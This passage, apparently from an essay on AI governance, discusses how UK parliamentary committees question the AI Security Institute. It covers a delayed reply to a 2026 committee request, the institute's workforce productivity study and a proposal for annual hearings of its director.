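Since the AI Council closed in 2023, parliamentary committees have been among the few outside bodies that can question AISI in public. In July 2026 Byrne's committee asked to meet AISI for its inquiry into AI, business and the future of the workforce. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter dated 7 September, Byrne (2026) complained that AISI had only just replied and had offered a date when MPs would be away for the party conferences. He told de Zoete that this was not how public institutions should work with Parliament, asked for an answer by 15 September and sent a copy to Narayan.

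AISI had some excuse, because the request arrived shortly before or during the July incident and much of the delay fell in the summer. But it has policy and operations staff as well as testers, and any of them could have confirmed a meeting with one email. AISI also had evidence directly relevant to the inquiry, a pilot study it had carried out with the government's Future of Work Unit and published in February. The study measured how much AI models raise productivity in common workplace tasks.

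AISI publishes far more than most government bodies, and it disclosed its July incident in detail. MPs still need to question it, because AISI decides what to leave out. MPs could read the November letter only because Burnham asked AISI to release it. A later Prime Minister could keep an inconvenient letter private.

If Parliament gives the government new powers that rely on AISI's judgement, it should also make sure it can examine that judgement. AISI's director could appear before a committee once a year and after any serious incident, with a private session for classified material. MPs could ask about the tests the institute had paused, the results it had not published and the advice ministers had not followed. The hearings would take a few days of the institute's time.
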